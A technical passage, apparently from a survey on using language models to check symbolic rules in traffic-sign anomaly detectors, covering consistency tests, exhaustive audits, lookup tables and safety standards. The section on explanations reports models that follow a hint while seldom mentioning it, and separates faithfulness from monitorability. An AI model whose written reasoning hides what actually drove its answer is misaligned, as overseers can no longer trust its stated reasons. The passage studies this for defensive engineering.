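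Rewording questions can change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models reworded questions about facts and mathematics. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 1.2 points when they took the majority answer across wordings, but for 21% of the questions, the answers to at least two wordings got different grades. With one small Qwen model, the majority grade differed from the original one on 23% of questions, yet accuracy didn't change because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A designer therefore has to compare verdicts state by state rather than count how many states each wording accepts.

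Some of these changes may be justified, because a few of the rewordings probably changed the question's meaning. People who checked about 1,250 of them agreed 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, that they asked exactly the same thing. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, are also old by now. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 9 or 10 out of 10 reworded pairs. That is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that changes 1% of its verdicts from one that changes 10%.

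Changes in a model's output probabilities can reveal inconsistency before a verdict flips. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes measuring how much these probabilities change when a prompt changes but its logic does not. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.95 with one wording and 0.55 with another, the verdict is the same but the difference is 0.40, and a third wording could easily reverse the verdict.

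Reordering the properties shouldn't change the verdict either, since the order of premises doesn't affect what follows from them. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". For one kind of inference, putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. These models are old, and better ones may be less affected. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), an exhaustive test by Tamba detected a preference for certain answer positions only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors to reveal a preference. The reorder test should also alternate the order of the answer options between "valid or invalid" and "invalid or valid".

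### Asking the negated question

Early language models often gave the same answer whether or not a sentence was negated. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) had models fill in the blank in pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". BERT, then a widely used model, ranked "fly" first for both. Its larger version gave the same top word for up to 54% of the pairs in a set of facts, and another model, ELMo, for up to 89%. But BERT could learn negation. After training on artificial sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new one correctly.

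The problem persists seven years later. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then repeated each question with "not" added. Any other city would have been a suitable answer to the negated version. The models repeated their original answer for 37% to 71% of the questions they had first answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 for 40%.

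This test probably overstates the risk to a detector. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a typing error, whereas asking whether a sign is impossible is quite natural. The risk may still be a concern, because the models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident in it, and a model should be very confident that stop signs are red.

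*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 350 logic questions, each with four variants. These questions are closer to a detector's question because their answers are "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". A negated variant reverses the correct answer, and a double negation keeps it. A contrapositive turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The last four columns give the share of cases in which a model answered both the original and the variant correctly.

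| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
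| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had been right 98.9% of the time on each of the five wordings, with independent errors, it would have got all five right in about 95% of cases instead of the actual 60%. Accuracy on one wording was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the others. However, the measure mixes consistency with correctness, because a model that made the same mistake on all five wordings would also count as a failure.

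The worst drops came from contrapositives and double negations, which a designer can keep out of a prompt. Simple negation caused fewer failures, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found large differences in accuracy between a negative prefix and the word "not", even when the meaning was identical. The negation test should therefore include both "impossible" and "not possible". Rules are also safer in positive form, such as "a stop sign is red" instead of "a stop sign must not be blue".

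More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal but had mixed effects on GPT-5.4. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 at high effort answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, although every question had a definite answer. A detector that treats that answer as a rejection would reject many valid states, so a designer who raises the reasoning effort should rerun all the tests.

### Adding a constraint

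Adding a hard rule never makes a rejected state valid, so the Prolog program that Kirchheim and colleagues used in LogicOOD passes this test by construction. A language model computes its verdict from the whole prompt, and a new sentence can change that verdict in either direction. Suppose the model has rejected "stop sign, blue, octagon" under the rule that a stop sign is a red octagon. Adding "a keep-right sign is a blue circle" doesn't make the blue stop sign valid, but it puts the word "blue" into a description of a normal sign. The model fails the test if it now accepts the blue stop sign.

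The added sentence must be a further requirement, not an exception. "Some private roads in Hawaii have blue stop signs" is a good reason to change the verdict if the question is which signs exist. To keep the test fair, the prompt should specify that a valid state must satisfy every rule and that no rule has exceptions.

Weighted rules can also fail this test. With weights of 5, 4 and 1, a state that breaks only the first rule has an outlier score of −5, and a detector with a threshold of −6 rejects it. If the designer adds a fourth rule with a weight of 2 and the state satisfies it, the score falls to −7 and the detector accepts the state. The designer can correct this by resetting the threshold, but only hard rules are guaranteed to pass the test.

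Most rules in a large knowledge base are irrelevant to any one sign, so studies of irrelevant information are a good guide to what the test might find. Kassner and Schütze put one misleading word before questions that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT filled in "talk". When BERT already considered the word likely, accuracy fell by 30 to 100 points, depending on the set of facts.

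In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) generated 500 arithmetic word problems and added statements that the solution didn't need. For comparison, they wrote problems of the same length in which every statement was needed. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Nothing added | One irrelevant statement | Three irrelevant chains of statements | Same length as the three chains, all relevant |
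|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 60.8% | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.8% | 43.4% | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 62.2% | 50.1% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

Llama and Qwen2.5-Math lost accuracy partly because the problems were longer and partly because the extra statements distracted them. QwQ-32B did slightly better on the equally long problems than on the original ones, so length doesn't explain its drop in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest of the four, lost less than 2 points, so a current model may well handle all 43 sign rules. Irrelevant statements lowered accuracy more when they mentioned the same people or objects as the question. For the blue stop sign, adding a rule about another blue sign is therefore a harder test than adding one about a yellow sign. Repeating a rule already in the prompt is a useful control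 because it adds length without adding information.

Leaving rules out is also risky. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), models had to identify which statements supported a conclusion. As more of these statements were removed, the models' ability to identify the remaining ones fell by up to 38%. A short prompt helps only if it still contains the rule for the reported class.

### Auditing all 1,720 states

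Road signs have so few states that a designer can test every one. A program sends all 1,720 states to the language model, takes the majority of five verdicts for each, and compares the results with the 43 valid states. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid states | 41 | 2 | 43 |
| Invalid states | 25 | 1,652 | 1,677 |

The model wrongly rejects 2 of the valid states (4.7%) and wrongly accepts 25 of the invalid ones (1.5%). Its verdicts match the rules on 98.4% of all states, but a model that rejected everything would match on 97.5%, so an audit should report the two kinds of error separately.

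A person can read all 27 disagreements in a few minutes. Some will be plain mistakes. Others may come from the vocabulary. For example, the rules might call a speed-limit sign red because of its border, while the model also accepts white. Japan's red triangular stop sign might also be among the disagreements if the prompt doesn't say that only German signs count.

The same number of wrong verdicts can do different amounts of harm, because rejecting a common sign matters far more than rejecting one that hardly ever appears. To judge the harm from false acceptances, the designer can run the concept detectors on a varied set of OOD images and count how often they output each of the 25 states. Wrongly accepting a state that the detectors never output has no effect in practice.

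The audit applies to one model, one prompt and one list of properties, and has to be repeated if any of them changes. Running the five consistency tests on every state as well takes up to 37 calls per state, or about 63,000 in all. The audit finds mistakes that the model makes every time, while the consistency tests find states that it got right by a narrow margin.

The answers for signs are known in advance, so the audit is partly practice for subjects where nobody has written the rules. In those subjects, people would have to judge samples of both the accepted and the rejected states. They should do this before seeing the model's verdicts, which could influence them.

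### Freezing the answers in a lookup table

Once the designer has corrected the 27 disagreements, the detector no longer needs the language model. It can look up each state in a table of the 1,720 stored verdicts, which the model provider's software updates can't change. The errors in the table are exactly the ones the audit counted, so the audit covers the running system and not just a sample of its behaviour.

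Freezing can also restore the guarantee for added constraints. After adding a rule, the designer asks the model about every state again but keeps a state as valid only if both the old table and the new answers accept it:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cap S_{\text{answers}}$$

No rejected state can then become valid. The drawback is that a false rejection also stays until a person corrects it.

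The method fails when there are too many properties, because each new one multiplies the number of states. Adding a border colour with 8 values would turn 1,720 states into 13,760, and adding a symbol with 50 values would turn those into 688,000. A program could still query the language model about every state, but people could check only a sample. The 1.1 trillion possible states in CelebA would take 35 years at 1,000 verdicts a second. The 14 attributes that Kirchheim and Ortmeier selected for their rule search allow only 16,384 states, so choosing fewer properties can make a full audit feasible again.

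A designer who needs all 40 attributes could instead ask the language model about pairs of attributes. There are 780 pairs, with 3,120 combinations of values, and a solver could reject any face that contains a combination the model rejected. This would miss combinations of three attributes that are odd only together. The designer could also store each verdict the first time a state occurs and reuse it whenever the state recurs, but nobody would have checked the verdict before its first use.

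A program can also repair stored answers that conflict. BeliefBank, a system that Kassner (2023) describes in *Structured Knowledge in Language Models*, stores a model's yes-or-no answers together with constraints such as "a bird is not a fish". A solver flips the answers that clash most with the others while keeping as many of the original answers as possible. The system also gives stored answers back to the model as context for related questions. In one of Kassner's examples, the model was given the wrong stored answer that a poodle is not a mammal and changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog, so the two answers became consistent but were both wrong.

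### Whether language models reason at all

Some researchers deny that any of this behaviour is reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models worked examples of logical inference and then replaced parts of them. On one task, their largest model scored 80.9% without examples and 92.8% with the original examples. It still scored 91.8% when they filled the examples with unrelated text from Wikipedia. When they told models that the meanings of AND and OR had been swapped, models of every size rarely adapted. They conclude that the models rely on associations between words and don't understand logical rules.

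Another possible explanation for the Wikipedia result is that the model could already do the inference and the examples taught it only the format of the answer. The failure to swap AND and OR is harder to dismiss, but it shows that the models had trouble overriding the usual definitions, not that they couldn't apply them. All of these models are also several generations old.

Højer's objection applies however well a model scores. A language model maps a text to probabilities for the next token, and it is trained to match the text it learns from. Neither requires it to treat logically equivalent prompts alike. Any consistency is therefore a statistical regularity, and Højer would call the process "inference" instead of reasoning. He describes the model as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. But a Prolog solver on a computer with finite memory also fits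 that description, so fitting it doesn't show that a system doesn't reason. We also can't tell what a network computes after training just from what it was trained to do.

Opedal and colleagues start from the opposite view, that modern models have strong deductive abilities. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.6% on their problems even when irrelevant statements were included. The problems were newly generated, so the model can't have reached that score by recalling stored solutions. A sceptic could reply that it had learned the pattern of such problems, but then the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means.

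If a model correctly judges all 1,720 states, the car is equally safe whether one calls the process reasoning or pattern matching, because the detector's error rates don't depend on the name. Højer's point about guarantees therefore doesn't matter for a frozen and fully audited table. It matters when the designer can't test every state, because success on the tested prompts then gives only statistical evidence about the rest.

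The result of Yan and colleagues also matters for a detector because the designer may need the model to follow a definition that conflicts with common usage, as in a toy dataset where stop signs are blue. To test whether the model does this, the designer can put the rule "in this dataset, a stop sign is a blue octagon" in the prompt and ask about all 40 states with the class "stop sign". The model passes if it accepts the blue octagon and rejects the other 39 states, including the red octagon.

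## Establishing what can be verified

A safety assessor decides whether the evidence for a system is good enough to deploy it. The assessor can compare all 43 hand-written traffic sign rules with the German regulations, and a program can confirm that every class has a rule and exactly one valid state. Kirchheim and colleagues consider reasoning about whether a knowledge base is complete an important step in a safety evaluation, and point out that reading a neural network's weights gives no comparable insight.

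This check proves only that the system rejects an input whenever the reported state breaks a rule. The system could still accept a blue stop sign if the colour network classifies it as red.

In a Markov logic network, the assessor can also read the weight of each rule, but has to work out the weights' combined effect. For example, suppose the earlier rules have weights 5, 4 and 1, and the combined score is $D_M \times p_D$, where $p_D$ is the share of ID inputs that look at least as unusual to a second detector. A threshold of −0.5 rejects the 5% of valid ID images with a share of 0.05 or less. An image that breaks the first rule scores $-5 \times p_D$, so the system rejects it only if its share is 0.1 or less. A blue stop sign with a share of 0.4 scores −2, so the system accepts it even though it breaks the rule with the largest weight.

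More rules make this worse. Kirchheim and Ortmeier give a weight of about 4.89 for the stop-sign rule. If all 43 rules had that weight, $D_M$ would be about −210 for a valid state and −205 for a state with one broken rule, so the combined score would barely distinguish a blue stop sign from a red one. The other weights may differ, but an assessor who has them can repeat the calculation and, if necessary, ask for a rule that rejects every state with a serious violation.

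A language model that judges states at run time has no rules or weights that a person can read in this way. The assessor can only send it prompts and record the answers. This is enough for a few thousand states, because the designer can audit every answer and store the answers in a fixed lookup table.

| Design | What an assessor can check in full | What only testing can show |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Every rule, and any class without one | Errors of the concept detectors |
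| Weighted rules | Every rule and weight, and the rule score of any state | Errors of the concept detectors and of the second score |
| Rules drafted by a language model | The same as for hand-written rules | Errors of the concept detectors |
| Frozen table of a model's verdicts | Every stored verdict, if the table is small | Errors of the concept detectors |
| Language model judging states at run time | The prompt and the model version | The verdicts, and errors of the concept detectors |
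| Multimodal model judging images | The prompt and the model version | Everything between the image and the verdict |

### Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

LogicOOD's solver rejects a state only for breaking a rule, so the broken rule it reports is the cause of the rejection. A language model can also explain its verdict, but the explanation is more generated text, and the model might have given the same verdict without it.

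A model's written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to reason at length mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

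*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, since a model can appear faithful and still leave out a factor that mattered.

The order of the properties or a confidence figure in a detector's prompt could act as an unintended hint. The task's simplicity is another concern. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on one. Checking a sign's colour and shape takes a step or two, so a strong model probably doesn't need to write anything down. If so, its explanations for signs deserve less trust than its explanations for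 long deductions.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four probes that a designer could run on a detector:

- Ask for the verdict without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning, such as "the detector reported red" for a blue sign, and let the model continue. If the verdict doesn't change, it did not depend on that step.
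- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The verdict should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the verdict survives, the content of the reasoning didn't matter.

*Position* (2026) describes another test, in which the designer changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation. Suppose a model rejects "priority road, yellow, square" and outputs the explanation that German priority-road signs are white. The designer changes "yellow" to "white". If the model still rejects the sign, the colour was not the deciding factor. If it accepts the sign once "square" becomes "diamond", the wording of the shape probably caused the rejection, and an engineer who had trusted the explanation would have corrected the wrong part of the prompt.

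Passing this test shows that the verdict depends on the colour, which may be all an operator needs to know, but it doesn't show that the written sentence describes the computation. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that only a model interpretable by design gives explanations one can safely trust. This standard is hard to meet for perception, where no such model performs well, but easy for sign rules.

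### Building a constraint into the network

Katzke, Lutz and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Guarantees for Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection through Logical Constraints*, propose building the guarantee into the neural network. They start from MultiplexNet, an existing method that makes a network's outputs obey a logical formula. The designer writes the formula as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For each alternative, the last layer transforms the output into a version that is certain to satisfy it, and a learned selector picks one of these versions.

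For example, suppose a network outputs a quality rating $q$ and an outlier score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the formula is "$q \ge 0.8$ or $s \ge 0.5$". One version of the output computes the rating as $0.8 + 0.2u$, where $u$ is between 0 and 1, so the rating is at least 0.8. The other computes the score as $0.5 + 0.5u$. Whichever version the selector picks, the formula holds for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

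MultiplexNet constrains only outputs. Katzke and colleagues want to extend it to relations between inputs and outputs, which could encode normal behaviour. They plan to test this first on a survey in which people accepted or rejected recommendations about benefits for invented job-seekers, treating unexpected reactions as anomalies. One constraint would make the model predict a high acceptance rate when the recommendation is to grant a benefit to a strong candidate. The paper is a four-page proposal without experimental results.

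Even if the extension works, it will guarantee only that the outputs satisfy the constraint. It would enforce a false constraint as reliably as a true one, and an anomaly that satisfies every constraint could still go undetected. If the concept detectors had to satisfy "a stop sign is a red octagon", they could never report a blue stop sign, and the reasoner would lose the contradiction it uses to detect the anomaly. The constraint should instead apply to the outlier score, where LogicOOD already achieves the same effect by giving every invalid state the top score.

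### A language model inside a logic that tolerates contradictions

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. A formal reasoner does all the logic and uses the model only to evaluate atomic statements such as "Valium is addictive", which contain no "and", "or" or "not". The reasoner queries the model separately on whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it.

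| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model takes the statement to be true |
| No | Yes | The model takes it to be false |
| Yes | Yes | A glut: the model has evidence both ways |
| No | No | A gap: the model has no evidence either way |

In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so one glut (a statement that is both true and false) would make the whole knowledge base useless. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make every other statement provable. Their system takes a majority vote over repeated answers and stores the result permanently, so that a statement can't change its truth value during a proof.

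Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner remains sound (whatever it derives follows from the premises) and complete (it can derive whatever follows). Once the language model's answers are stored, the model is just a table that assigns a truth value to each atomic statement, and the logic already had sound and complete proof rules for every such table. The theorem would therefore hold even if the table were filled by coin flips. Allen and colleagues call the results metalogical and test the quality of the answers separately. The theorem also assumes that the words sent to the model express the formula correctly.

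In that separate test, six models judged answers to 400 questions from each of two factual benchmarks. For the three larger models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking both questions raised the F1 score from 0.633 to 0.699 on one benchmark and from 0.657 to 0.736 on the other. But the models gave a definite answer to only 59% and 58% of the benchmark questions, and the F1 scores exclude the rest, while the single-question method had to answer every question. A fairer comparison would also let that method skip the 41% of questions it was least certain about. Current models probably make fewer errors than these older ones.

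The medication example shows how the system finds errors in a knowledge base of 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. Allen and colleagues made some of the rules false on purpose. One false rule was that benzodiazepines are non-addictive. From this rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the reasoner derived that Valium is non-addictive. GPT-4o could refute this, so the system recorded a contradiction between the knowledge base and the model. The reasoner derived 712 statements and found 92 contradictions and 2 gaps, and the knowledge base remained usable throughout. The contradictions included 25 about opioids being non-addictive and 11 about beta-blockers being safe for people with asthma.

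The 92 contradictions come from far fewer wrong rules, since a false rule about opioids produces a contradiction for every opioid in the list. Turning this count into a detection rate would require knowing how many false conclusions GPT-4o failed to refute. The planted errors contradicted well-documented medical facts, so they were probably easier to catch than a subtle mistake in a real database.

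For an OOD detector, this method looks most useful for checking drafted rules before deployment. The reasoner would derive "this priority-road sign is white" from the false rule that priority-road signs are white, and a second language model might refute that conclusion. If the model that drafted the rule did the check instead, it might well confirm the mistake, and the system would then store that answer permanently.

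### Updates that change verdicts

Allen and colleagues let a user clear a stored answer and ask again when new evidence casts doubt on it. If a detector calls a hosted language model, the answers it receives can also change without a user's request, because the provider may replace the model under the same name. The new model could be more accurate on average and still reject a common sign that the old one accepted.

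Version pinning means fixing the exact model, and the designer should also fix the prompt, the settings and the serving software. With a hosted model, this works only until the provider retires the version. With an open-weight model, the designer can keep the file and have the system check at each start that the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, hasn't changed. Before any update, a program should send the same states to the old and new versions and list every verdict that changed. Testing only a sample of the states can miss rare changes.

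Logs let engineers investigate a wrong verdict afterwards. Each entry needs the image, the detectors' outputs and confidences, the full prompt, the model version, the raw answer and the action the vehicle took. Without the model version, an engineer who corrects the state and reruns the reasoner might test a different model from the one that made the mistake.

Software standards already cover much of this. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European railway software standard EN 50716, requires configuration management at every safety level. At the two highest levels, it also requires traceability, data recording and an analysis of each change's impact.

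### What road and rail standards ask for

Rail standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. CENELEC marks machine learning as "not recommended" at all four levels in its table of software architecture techniques, partly because nobody can analyse the structure of trained software to tell how much of it the tests have covered. CENELEC does recommend checking input values for plausibility, and it highly recommends decision tables as a modelling technique at every level. The 43 sign rules amount to a decision table, but the networks that supply the colour and shape are still machine learning.

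CENELEC also regards machine learning as valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic can't fully specify the requirements. Recognising a colour in a photograph is such a case, but Boolean logic can fully specify the rule that stop signs are red, so the standard doesn't support replacing the solver with a language model for signs.

A language model that drafts rules in advance is in a better position. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment open for comment until June 2026, adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, without new technical requirements. One of its stated aims is to clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. A model that drafts rules is such a tool, and people can verify its output as they would any other specification.

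ISO 26262 is the general functional safety standard for road vehicles. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), it requires independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of failures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for systems that use AI. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes its life cycle, which includes monitoring the AI's behaviour at run time. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover specific AI methods in detail, so designers won't find a required AUROC or a ruling on language models in it.

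Independence is hard to achieve in these detectors. Separate colour and shape networks are only partly independent of the class network, because all three were trained on the same photographs. When a multimodal model names the class and then judges its own answer, that judgement is hardly independent.

Rail engineers also define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In a weld inspection example from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, experts set limits on the brightness of the image, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and the position of the part. Ordinary code can check limits like these, but departures that nobody can express as a measurement require an OOD detector.

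Even together, these documents don't provide a route to approval. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) reports that no standard certification path exists for deep learning in rail. Parts of a more detailed international specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, were still committee drafts in April 2026.

### Statistical evidence instead of proof

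Supporters of statistical evidence can point out that safety levels are defined by failure rates, and that a proof about the reasoner covers only a small part of the risk. The traffic-sign rules missed about 28% of OOD images, even though the solver made no mistakes on them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that its statistical methods apply largely regardless of the technology, though machine learning needs extra care. If a language model's measured error rate is low enough, it seems arbitrary to reject the model for lacking a proof when the colour network has none either.

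The required rates are too low to measure directly. If a system runs for $t$ hours without a dangerous failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/t$ per hour. The table applies this bound to the upper limits that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list for each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
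| SIL 2 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles could finish the SIL 1 test in under two weeks of continuous driving, but the SIL 4 test would take 34 years. Strictly speaking, testing would have to start over with each new version of the model.

The classifier and monitor only have to meet these rates together, so the statistical case is stronger than the table suggests. Suppose a classifier dangerously misreads an unfamiliar object once in 1,000 hours. To stay below the SIL 1 limit, the monitor must miss less than 1% of these cases. About 300 test cases without a miss would support that miss rate with 95% confidence, and a test of that size is quite practical. A monitor that missed 28% would leave the rate of dangerous errors at 28 times the limit.

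The 300 cases would have to be a random sample of the unfamiliar objects that vehicles will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample in advance. A perfect score on photographs of textures is little evidence of how the monitor will perform on foreign signs. The calculation also needs a target for the monitor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already derived such targets, and argues that nobody has done so for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person.

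This objection applies to the concept detectors whichever reasoner uses their output, so it doesn't by itself favour rules over a language model. A proved reasoner adds no further error rate to estimate, and changing one of its rules doesn't require new road tests of the rest. A language model lacks these advantages when there are too many states to audit, and its designer then has to gather statistical evidence for the reasoning as well as the perception.

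Engineers can use both kinds of evidence in one system. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) analysed an autonomous train's steering system with formal methods and added a program that checks the perception system's output at run time. They then connected the real perception system and checker to the formal model and simulated signal detection to estimate how often the safety properties held and to look for weaknesses in both the AI and the checker.
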